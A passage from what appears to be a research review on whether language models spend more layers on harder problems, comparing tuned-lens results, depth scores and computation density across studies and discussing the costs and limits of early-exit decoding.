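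In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy and the total probability of family words such as "uncle" and "sister" both started to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The result for family words is useful because models often get long chains wrong, and this measure doesn't depend on a correct answer.

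The researchers also changed one relation in a story and copied vectors from the original version into the altered one to find the layer at which information about the relation left the changed word's position. With longer chains of relations, models generally started moving this information in earlier layers and used more layers to combine it. The researchers describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited.

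The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that Curth and colleagues fine-tuned on the task without preserving their general language ability. These models used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers earlier on short chains. Csordás and colleagues found only a marginal change after fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic, but small models they trained on arithmetic from the start used more depth for later steps. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, even if ordinary pre-training doesn't reliably teach them to.

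A model can also have information about difficulty without using more layers for hard problems. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of 60 models. On one set of competition problems, the classifiers' predictions had a correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty ratings. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) measured how many dimensions a model's vectors span while it solves a MATH problem. Given one random problem from the easiest group and one from the hardest, this number would correctly identify the harder one 96% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model. Differences in solution length could explain some of this accuracy, since a longer series of vectors can span more dimensions.

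### Can all of these results hold?

The three main measures count different things:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation density | Edges needed to match the full output | Which layers the edges are in |
| First layer in the lead | Layers before the final token ranks first at the last position | Work at other positions |
| Depth score | How deep the layers are that affect later tokens | Work that affects only the current token |

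Suppose a 32-layer model uses its first 16 layers at every position to collect information for later tokens, and its last 16 to choose the next token. When the next word is "the", the tuned lens might rank it first at layer 5, and later layers don't change the ranking. When the next word is "Warsaw", an attention head in layer 20 has to bring it to the last position. The trace for "Warsaw" may also need more edges to connect the right words. But the depth score is the same for both words, because it depends on the first 16 layers.

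The results on common words are therefore compatible with the flat depth scores. Even where both studies use MQuAKE, Gupta and colleagues compare tokens within an answer, while Csordás and colleagues compare questions with different numbers of steps.

The conclusions are harder to reconcile. Csordás and colleagues argue that models process everything "on a fixed computation budget", while Gupta and colleagues argue that models vary how they use their depth according to complexity. The depth score supports the first claim only for computation that later tokens use. The lens results show that some tokens can be read at earlier layers than others, but every layer still runs, and later layers may keep changing the rest of the distribution.

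Curth and colleagues' work comes closest to a real conflict, because they also vary the number of reasoning steps and find a difference in some models. Computing all three measures on their stories would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or the tasks. The stories would need padding to equal length, since density depends on graph size.

### Stopping early

If predictions for easy tokens settle early, a model could save time by skipping the remaining layers. This technique, called early exit, decodes an intermediate layer to get the next token. *River-LLM* (2026) estimates that letting each token stop at its own layer could make a model 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy. If time is proportional to the number of layers, the average token would use about 30% of them. The estimated speedup doesn't include the time needed to decide when to stop or to replace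 the missing computation.

Checking whether the prediction has settled takes substantial computation, as *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) explains, because the model has to multiply the current vector by the output matrix. In Llama 3 8B, this matrix has about 525 million entries, while a whole layer has about 218 million weights, so one check takes more computation than running two layers.

The layer where a token exits also depends on the stopping rule. In GPT2-XL, the method in *ADEPT* (2026) spread exits widely across the layers, while two older methods mostly stopped in the last quarter of the layers. *FREE* (2025), which studies early exit in an image-captioning model, reports that common words mostly come from the first layers and rare words from deeper ones. This agrees with the lens results, but exits trained to predict words early can, like a tuned lens, add information that the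 original layers didn't have.

Early exit may help less in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) argues that recent pre-training methods spread information flow more evenly across the layers, which may make tokens settle later. If so, determiners may not settle as early in current models as they do in Pythia and Llama 3.

The missing computation is a problem because later tokens attend to earlier positions at every layer. If a token stops at layer 10, later tokens have nothing to attend to at its position in the layers above. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers barely affect later tokens, which suggests that stopping in the second half of the network should do little harm to the rest of the text. But they skipped one layer at a time, while early exit skips all the remaining layers.
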